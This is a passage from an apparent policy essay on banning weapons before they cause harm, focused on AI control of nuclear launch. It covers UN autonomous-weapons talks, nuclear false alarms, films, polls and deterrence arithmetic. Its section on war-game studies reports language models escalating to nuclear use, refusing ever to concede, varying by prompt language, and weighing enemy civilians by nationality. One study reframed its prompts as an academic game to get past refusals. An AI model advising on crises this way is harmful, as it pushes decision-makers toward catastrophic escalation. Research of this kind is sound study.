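In another respect, the nuclear rule already follows Rosert and Sauer's advice, because its main versions require a person to keep a certain role rather than ban a kind of machine.

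### From votes in New York to the talks in Geneva

The autonomous weapons campaign has won UN votes by wide margins. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons in 2023, the year the UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). The First Committee's vote a year later was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In December 2025 the full Assembly passed another resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

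Support has therefore been nearly universal and steady for three years. The resolutions' requests were modest. Stop Killer Robots (2025) noted with some satisfaction that the 2025 text urged members of the convention to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", but a government could vote for that text and still oppose a treaty.

Meanwhile, the experts in Geneva were working under a 2023 mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, kept revising a single draft called the rolling text. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiating. A year later, more than 70 countries held that view. On 5 September 2026, the Dutch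 foreign minister announced that all 128 members of the convention had reached consensus in the group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's members still had to decide whether to turn the text into law. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, which they hold every few years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported such negotiations or were open to them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

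The conference never formally began its work. Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, so they talked informally all week, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reports that two EU diplomats named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among the other countries resisting binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts.

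Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf said that the text avoids the word "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". States will draft the instrument before they decide whether it is binding. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing.

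The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The ICRC has the better case, because thirteen years of discussion have produced permission to draft something that may bind nobody, and any member can still block it. Switzerland can answer that Russia and the United States have now consented to the word "instrument", and that a treaty without either country would not govern the armies most likely to use the weapons.

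ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. A ban on such weapons adopted in 2028 would come after some use and probably some deaths, so it would no longer be pre-emptive in the sense the campaign meant in 2013.

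The laser protocol passed in the same forum, also by consensus, because by October 1995 no major power was determined to stop it. The consensus requirement blocks a treaty only when a state is determined to object. States that want a treaty could leave the forum, as Norway and others did to ban cluster munitions in 2008, and Rauf says the most committed are increasingly prepared to do this if the Geneva talks stay blocked. A drone treaty that many states did not join could still change what its members buy and sell. Leaving the forum would be much less useful for nuclear launch, because only the nine nuclear-armed states have anything to give up.

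The talks also count against a simple reading of Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of a third of states, beyond which a norm is supposed to spread rapidly. Half of the world's states are at least open to a binding rule on autonomous weapons, but support for one has not spread rapidly among the states whose participation matters most.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Had anyone been hurt? | What made the danger imaginable? | What did states give up? | Could others check? | Did the rule hold? |
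|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons (1899) | Hardly anyone | Familiar balloons | A weapon that did not work yet | Yes, use was visible | No, it lapsed as aircraft improved |
| Gas shells (1899) | No | Fear of suffocation | A weapon no army had | Use was visible | No, but a later ban built on it |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | No | A test in space; Soviet boasts | An inferior way to deliver a warhead | Partly, by tracking satellites | Yes, though now under strain |
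| Nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971) | No | A warning at the UN | Little, as submarines were better | Partly, by observation | Yes, with little temptation |
| Environmental modification (1977) | Unknown | Leaked reports of rainmaking | Techniques that mostly did not exist | Poorly | No formal complaint |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | A few people, mostly by accident | Medical evidence; everyday knowledge of blindness | One use of a working technology | Only from injuries | Largely |
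| Autonomous weapons (talks since 2014) | Probably, in limited use | The image of the killer robot | Nothing yet; a ban would cost a lot | With difficulty, as software decides | No binding rule exists |
| AI control of nuclear launch (promises since 2022) | No | False alarms, films and simulations | Little that any state is known to want | Hardly at all | No known breach |

The bans on gas shells and on nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed are the clearest examples of restrictions that came before any harm. The balloon ban nearly belongs with them, since the bombs over Venice did so little damage. The ban on blinding lasers was also almost pre-emptive, but doctors could already examine a few eye injuries, most of them accidental. The ban on environmental modification followed a five-year military operation. A rule against AI control of nuclear launch belongs with the first group if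 it covers only decisions made by the machine itself. If it also covers software that misleads people, the false alarms of 1980 count as limited harm, or at least as a warning.

Most of the table fits the sceptic's prediction about advance bans. The orbital and seabed rules have lasted, but they required states to give up little. The balloon and gas rules failed when war made the weapons attractive. Blinding lasers are the main exception, though only a partial one because the ban left so much unrestricted.

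Prior suffering explains the outcomes less well. Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed had never hurt anyone, yet the bans on both lasted. Ease of verification doesn't separate the successes from the failures either, since bombing from the air was the easiest breach to see and the ban on it failed fastest. That is mildly encouraging for a promise to keep AI from controlling nuclear launch, which nobody can verify. But even an unverified rule is safer if using the weapon reveals the breach. After a nuclear strike, outsiders might never learn whether a person or a program had given the order, and a government would have a strong reason to say it was a person.

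Today AI launch control most resembles nuclear weapons in orbit. Governments can renounce either with little sacrifice because they have an option they prefer, which for launch decisions is to leave them to a leader. The balloon ban shows that such a preference can change within a decade, and its five-year limit openly allowed for that. The promises on human control have no expiry date, but most of them would be easy to withdraw.

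These eight cases do not establish a general rule of arms control, because they are too few to separate the effects of usefulness, visibility, timing and great-power support, which often occurred together. The selection is also biased, because weapons that governments never managed to restrict leave no treaty to study. At The Hague in 1899, Russia also proposed a ban on submarines, before the type then under development had sunk a ship, but the conference declined. A fair test would need a list of every weapon that someone tried to restrict in advance, including the forgotten attempts. It would also need a way to tell whether a government gave up a weapon it wanted or had never wanted it, and for most of these treaties the archives that could settle this are incomplete or closed.

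## Near misses, simulations and fiction as substitutes for a disaster

Campaigners against blinding lasers could point to a few accidental injuries. No AI system has injured anyone by launching nuclear weapons, and such a launch is harder to picture than blindness. People who want to condemn it in advance therefore draw on false alarms that ended safely, simulated crises and films. These can frighten an audience, but the fear might lead people either to see automating a launch as disgraceful or just to ask for a more reliable computer.

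### A practice attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, computers at the warning command NORAD showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The system automatically sent the warning to other command centres, including the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, and officers convened an emergency conference. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though President Jimmy Carter was not on board. The warning teams then checked with the satellite and radar sites. None had detected a launch, and the officers called off the alert within minutes.

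The missiles were part of an exercise scenario that had got into the live system. UPI (2019) blames a lieutenant colonel who used the wrong machine and accidentally loaded a war-games tape, as well as the computers that failed to catch the mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, says the apparent cause was routine testing on an overloaded computer. In both accounts, the sensors worked properly and people had fed the computers a fake attack.

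The most famous detail of the story, a series of night-time calls to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, may belong to a different alarm. In a passage quoted by Unredacted (2012), Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Odom called again to say the number was 2,200, and a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's collection links these calls to the November alarm, but that alarm came at about eleven in the morning in Washington. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* places the calls in June 1980, when a faulty chip caused an alarm in the middle of the night.

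At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel Odom to say that a warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Stanislav Petrov's decision

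The alarm that campaigners retell most often happened in the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was working a 12-hour shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow where computers analysed satellite data on the American missile fields (Korducki, 2025). Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded and the screen showed a warning of one missile launch, then of four more. Petrov later said that he only had to pick up the phone to the top commanders, but he could not move and felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan" (WGBH, 2017).

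Stanislav Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the satellites showed only five missiles, too few to cripple the Soviet Union, and the United States would have opened a war with a barrage. He also distrusted the satellite system because it was new. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected the missiles until some minutes later, so at first he had only those two reasons. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

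Petrov's story became the campaign's favourite because it has a named hero, a computer that was wrong, and reasoning that a listener can follow in a minute. One man's decision also seems to have been all that prevented a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* presents the story in a series called "Heroes and Hiccups". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave Petrov a posthumous award in 2018. Brookings uses the episode to ask whether an AI system would have reached the same prudent conclusion, and credits Petrov's "basic human essence and character".

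The short version of the Petrov story leaves out that others could still have prevented a war after he made his report. Podvig's study of Soviet plans found that the leadership still meant to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. If Petrov had reported a real attack, the next quarter of an hour would have been very dangerous, but the Soviet Union probably would not have launched.

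Petrov's reasoning did not require anything uniquely human. A programmer could easily write a rule that five missiles are too few to be a real attack. Both the rule and Petrov's judgement would fail if an enemy opened with a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says that AI in early warning could either lower or raise nuclear risks.

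One success is also weak evidence about how reliable people are. An officer who wrongly passed on half of all false alarms as real attacks would still have stopped this one half the time. Even if people had caught ten serious false alarms out of ten, statisticians would not rule out a failure rate of 26 per cent at their usual threshold, because a system with that rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all ten. The sample is also biased, because a failure might leave nobody to record it.

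Petrov thought luck had played a part. He said in interviews that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and that one of them might well have reported an attack had he been on duty instead.

The alarms of 1979 and 1983 support human control in different ways. People created the false attack in 1979 and sensor data showed it was false, whereas in 1983 a person doubted a sensor that was wrong. An independent source of information helped both times, so the alarms are as much an argument for separate sensors, and enough time to consult them, as for having a person in charge.

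### How a near miss becomes reassuring

A near miss can make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but tend to count near misses as successes. In one of their experiments, students and NASA staff judged the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

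Another experiment put people in charge of a simulated Mars rover. They learned that a severe sandstorm was 95 per cent likely and that such a storm had a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Both groups had the same odds, but those who knew about the earlier storms felt safer. According to the researchers' explanation on PreventionWeb, near misses change how dangerous a hazard feels rather than how likely people think it is.

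The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. AIHA, an association of workplace safety specialists, calls the two versions "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, and says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

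Officials presented the 1979 false alarm as evidence of the system's resilience. A declassified memo to Carter, published by the National Security Archive, says that the system transmitted the warning to the command centres as designed. It attributes public concern to people "unfamiliar with the technical and procedural safeguards". But Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

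Campaigners have a related problem with Petrov, whose story they can honestly tell in two ways. To argue for keeping a person in the loop, they want the resilient version, in which he shows that people can be trusted, but it may persuade listeners that the existing arrangements work. To cause alarm, they need the vulnerable version, in which the world survived because an unusually sceptical officer happened to be on duty. That version raises doubts about the human safeguard and may persuade listeners that a better computer should replace the officer.

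### War games between language models

Unlike a near miss, a simulation can play out the disaster itself. Researchers have simulated nuclear crises with large language models, the kind of AI that produces text in systems such as ChatGPT. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first such study to attract wide attention. It tested five models, all now obsolete, and each ran a world of eight invented countries for 14 turns. All five escalated at times, often suddenly, but they rarely used nuclear weapons.

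*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a much more frightening result. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

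On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, described to them only in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating up to three steps beyond the model's choice, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

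At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

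GPT-5.2 lost every game it played without a deadline and used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of them. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters, so a test without time pressure would have made it look safe.

Some of this is probably due to the scoring. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the difference in violence, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A player could therefore win by repeatedly going one step further than its opponent, which is a poor model of a war that could destroy both countries.

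League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give a reason to take this objection seriously. Their AI players had a border dispute, nuclear weapons and no set goals, and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear launches soon followed. League and Dawson say they did too few runs of each version to separate the effect of the goal from the models' own tendencies.

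Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' behaviour in these games to their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. A model trained on such text would learn governments' threats but not their private doubts about carrying them out. Panda and Reddie add that these games provide data about language models, whereas military war games are run to study human judgement.

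That limits what we can learn about people from Payne's results, but it doesn't make them irrelevant to software that might advise a general. Payne worries about language models' influence on targeting, assessments of escalation and communication in a crisis. He does not suggest that anyone wants to give the models launch authority. But an adviser that never proposes a concession could be dangerous even if a person makes every decision.

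### Does the result depend on the question?

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. The scenarios were designed so that launching always guaranteed victory. The task was a single move in what the prompt called an academic game, a framing used because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language (English, Japanese, French or Portuguese) 30 times.

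Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, but others varied a lot from one language to another. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

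Touchent suggests that Japanese text reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. Japanese has a prefix for things the bomb irradiated, including pianos, streetcars and trees. If that explains the restraint seen in Japanese, the stigma that grew from Hiroshima has partly passed into software through language. This would support the sceptic in an odd way, since the restraint would still come from a real disaster. But the evidence is thin, because French also brought Sonnet's launches to zero in that scenario and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

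*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, is the largest study so far. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

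Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model. The five runs of each question all gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

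A rate below 2 per cent is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent, which is the share of games that included nuclear use. An average game had about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the difference presumably comes from Payne's scoring, deadlines and rising tension, which a single question does not have.

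| Study | Models | Amount of play | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | Eight countries over 14 turns, repeated | Rare |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | In 95% of games |
| League and Dawson | Not comparable | A few runs of three versions | Only after one side received a fixed goal |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per combination | From 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
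| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers, including subjects other than escalation | In under 2% of escalation answers |

Other simulations have been less destructive than Payne's. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes games in which nuclear strikes were usually limited and aimed at military targets, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

Critics can also point out that developers have replaced most of these models. Newer ones may behave better, but they can still be sensitive to details. In an informal test in November, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) examined whether models would destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 when they were Chinese.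 The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. One blogger's test can't establish how a military system would behave, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models have fixed the problem.

The studies are good evidence that language models are unreliable advisers in a nuclear crisis, but poor evidence of how often AI would start a war, because no study has tested a real command system. Newspapers mostly covered the risk of AI starting a war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a *New York Post* headline that called "bloodthirsty" models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The article calls the headline accurate, but no humans played Payne's game. Payne does cite an earlier comparison in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

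### What films have changed

The best-documented case of a film influencing this field began on 4 June 1983, when Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, the military hands control of its missiles to a computer after some officers refuse to launch in a drill. A teenager breaks into the computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

*Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, describes what followed. A few days later, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Officials began a review, and in September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

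Kaplan's account connects the film, the question and the directive through named people and dates, so it is much stronger than the usual claim that a film "raised awareness". But experts had worried about intruders in military computers for years, and the screenwriters had consulted one of them, Willis Ware, a RAND engineer who had warned about the problem in 1967. The film brought that warning to a viewer who could order a review. The directive dealt with break-ins and eavesdropping but did not forbid anyone to automate a launch, which was the film's other subject.

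Reagan wrote in his diary that autumn that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him "greatly depressed". He also wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war. A vivid film can therefore strengthen a viewer's existing beliefs, and a supporter of nuclear deterrence may come away wanting a better deterrent.

The influence of *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is harder to establish. Its Soviet "doomsday machine" retaliates automatically and nobody can switch it off, but an American general triggers it by ordering an attack, abusing authority he was given in advance. The film gave journalists and scholars a lasting name for systems such as Perimeter. John F. Kennedy ordered the first electronic locks on American nuclear weapons in June 1962, a year and a half before the film opened, although people sometimes credit the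 film with them.

Skynet entered the debate through *The Terminator* (1984), in which this defence computer becomes conscious and starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity. Researchers use such films to attract readers. Payne, for example, titled the post announcing his study *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a line from *WarGames*, and joked that it was "a WOPR", the name of the film's computer.

In October 2023 Bruce Reed, an aide to Joe Biden, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and had found plenty more to worry about. Biden signed a broad executive order on AI that month, though his staff had been preparing it for months and Reed did not say that the film had changed anything in it. A year later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but nothing on record connects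 the film to the talks with China.

Campaigners at the Future of Life Institute released *Artificial Escalation* in 2023, a short drama in which the United States and China have built AI into their nuclear command systems and a crisis moves too fast for officers to stop it. Unlike *The Terminator*, it does not depend on a malicious machine. That makes it closer to the fear of Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, that present-day systems will overwhelm leaders with information and amplify the blind spots in their thinking. Viewing figures do not show whether such a film changed its viewers' minds, let alone a government's policy.

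Surveys provide slightly better evidence of fiction's influence than anecdotes do. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This link does not prove that the films persuaded anyone, because people who already dislike such weapons may choose to watch those films.

Fiction may also make people fear the wrong thing. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would give up the launch decision and that the threat shown in films distracts from more likely dangers, such as miscalculation and faster weapons. The first claim is too strong, since both superpowers delegated some launch authority during the Cold War, but the second is persuasive. A viewer of *The Terminator* learns to fear a machine that fires by itself, which the narrow rule already forbids, but learns nothing about software that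 misreads a radar signal.

### What the public says

Americans clearly prefer that humans control decisions to kill. The table gives two polls from early 2026, when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was in the news.

| Poll | Sample | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) | 1,976 US adults, February | A human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force | 79% in favour |
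| ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) | 2,200 US adults, March | Decisions about lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| ARI | The same | Whether AI weapons should ever be permitted to kill in war without a final human decision | 29% agree, 57% disagree |

The first result hardly varied by party, with 81 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans in favour. But answers to the two ARI questions depended heavily on the wording. Three-quarters of the sample wanted human judgement, yet almost three in ten accepted that AI weapons might sometimes decide to kill on their own, an idea nearly everyone would reject if there were a taboo.

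None of these questions mentions nuclear weapons. But in a survey on AI and national security reported in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 96 per cent of respondents wanted humans rather than AI to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The respondents seem to have been mostly people who follow the subject professionally, so the figure is better evidence of specialists' views than of voters'. Researchers have also run a survey experiment on automated nuclear threats, but they designed it to test whether such threats are credible.

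Surveys about nuclear weapons suggest that people's stated principles are an unreliable guide to what they would approve in a war. In a survey by UMass Amherst, 83 per cent of Americans said it should never be legally permissible to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area. But in a study published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a hypothetical war with Iran to a sample of Americans, and about six in ten approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and spare 20,000 American soldiers. People who reject AI launch decisions in general might likewise accept one in a story where it saves their country, and a useful poll would give them that choice.

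### Repairs and blame

Officials have usually responded to these warnings by trying to improve the machinery. After the 1979 alarm, the US Air Force built a separate facility so that nobody would have to run tests on the live warning computers. After June 1980, engineers replaced the faulty circuit and improved the checks for errors in messages. The Soviet Union changed its satellite warning system after Petrov's false alarm. These repairs were sensible and probably made nuclear war less likely, but they also allowed governments to treat each incident as solved.

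Researchers who study language models tend to respond in the same way. Panda and Reddie think developers can use Payne's findings to adjust training, and they urge strategists to write more about restraint so that future models will learn from it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two simple changes to the set-up of an earlier war game greatly reduced escalation, and concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, is stricter and would keep the results of these games out of policy and crisis response unless there is an "auditable safety case", meaning documented evidence that the system is safe for that use. A good enough system could meet even this condition.

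Simulations mainly create demand for better machines. Near misses do too, but they also worry people who learn how much depended on luck. Films come closest to creating stigma, because they make a computer with launch authority seem monstrous and foolish. They also give people a quick way to ridicule the idea, and an official who proposed it would have to explain how it differed from Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the Terminator films.

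But stigma has to attach to someone, and false alarms and fiction offer few people to blame. Protesters against napalm could name the company that made it and the government that dropped it. The false alarms were blamed on a broken chip or remembered for a hero, and in *The Terminator* most of the blame falls on the machine. AI Frontiers predicts that an American leader who proposed trusting AI with nuclear war would soon lose the power to do it. No leader has yet tested this prediction, but if it is right, the stigma would be real, because voters would be punishing a person for the proposal before anyone had been hurt.

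## Why a state might break the promise, and whether the promise costs anything

No head of government is known to want a machine to make the launch decision. Sceptics conclude that promises of human control are worthless, because governments have renounced something none of them wanted. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning a statement that can be made or broken without penalty. It carries little information, since a government that secretly planned to automate its launches would make the same promise. Jake Sullivan came close to conceding the sceptics' point in Lima when he said he saw no imminent risk.

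A promise that is easy to make can still affect what gets built. If the specification for new launch-order equipment requires an officer to act before any message leaves, the contractor designs a console, a staffed post and a lock around that step. A later government that wanted to remove the officer would have to pay for a redesign and new tests, and justify them. These choices are coming up now because the United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. If a government breaks its promise, its rivals and allies can accuse it of violating a specific commitment, not just of being reckless.

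Promises like this are easiest to obtain before any military depends on the technology, but promises made that early may also be the easiest to abandon, as governments showed when they let the balloon declaration lapse. Their value depends on how strong the reasons for breaking them could become. A government might give launch decisions to AI to make its nuclear threats more believable, or to be sure of retaliating after an enemy had killed its leaders.

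### A threat its maker cannot withdraw

When two countries can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide, so the target has good reason to expect the leader who made the threat to back down. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied past crises and found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve anything beyond self-defence.

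The strategist Thomas Schelling compared these confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent the crash. A leader can try something similar by threatening in public, putting missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers, but somebody still has to choose to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, argue that automation goes further, because a computer does not take into account that a launch would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to. A leader who cannot switch the system off in time can no longer back down.

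A small example with invented numbers shows when this would work. One nuclear-armed country, the attacker, seizes land from a neighbour and threatens a nuclear strike if the neighbour's ally, which also has nuclear weapons, intervenes. Different numbers would change the thresholds.

| Outcome | Value to the attacker | Value to the ally |
|---|---|---|
| The ally gives way | +100 | −100 |
| The ally intervenes and the attacker retreats | 0 | 0 |
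| Nuclear war | −1,000 | −1,000 |

If the ally intervenes while the attacker's leader still has a choice, retreating is worth 0 and launching is worth −1,000, so a rational leader retreats. Leaders can panic, though, so suppose the ally puts the chance of a launch at 5 per cent. The ally's expected loss from intervening is then 50 (5 per cent of 1,000), while its loss from giving way would be 100, so it intervenes and the threat fails.

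Now the attacker announces that a computer will launch as soon as it detects an intervention. The ally thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the system exists and is on. Intervening would make a launch certain if the system is on, and would still carry the earlier 5 per cent chance if it is not. The total chance of a launch is 10 per cent plus 5 per cent of the remaining 90, or 14.5 per cent. Intervening now has an expected loss of 145, which is more than the loss from giving way. With these numbers, the ally gives way if it puts the chance that the system is on above about 5.3 per cent.

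Automation makes this difference only because the ally expected a human leader to back down. If the attacker were defending its own capital, the ally might already put the chance of a launch at 60 per cent, and the attacker would not need a machine to raise it.

False alarms change the calculation for both sides. If the system has a 10 per cent chance of firing by mistake during the crisis even when the ally gives way, giving way no longer guarantees safety. The ally then needs to be about 5.8 per cent confident that the system is real before it gives way, slightly more than with a perfect system. The effect on the attacker is much larger. If the ally is certain to give way, switching on a perfect system is worth 100 to the attacker. With a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken launch it is worth 78, and with a 10 per cent chance it is worth −10, which is worse than retreating. The attacker breaks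 even at about 9 per cent, which has to cover both the chance of a mistaken launch and the chance that the ally intervenes anyway. The risk also grows with time. A 2 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each month adds up to more than one in five over a year.

Bluffing is better for the attacker than either. If the attacker announces the system but leaves it off, it gains 100 when the ally gives way and can still retreat when the ally doesn't. But the ally can work this out too, and will be slower to believe the next announcement.

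### Testing automated threats on voters and politicians

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory on three British samples. They registered their predictions in advance. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

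They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically once its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was on.

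In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two explicit threats. For a second sample of about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because an automatic system might have an override. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Because this sample was so small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

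The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat that left the decision to Putin.

| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line? | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% and 38.5%) |
| Should Britain cross the line? | More opposition: 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% | More opposition, but not statistically significant | Support about 9 points lower |
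| How likely is Russia to launch by accident? | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% and 26.3%) |

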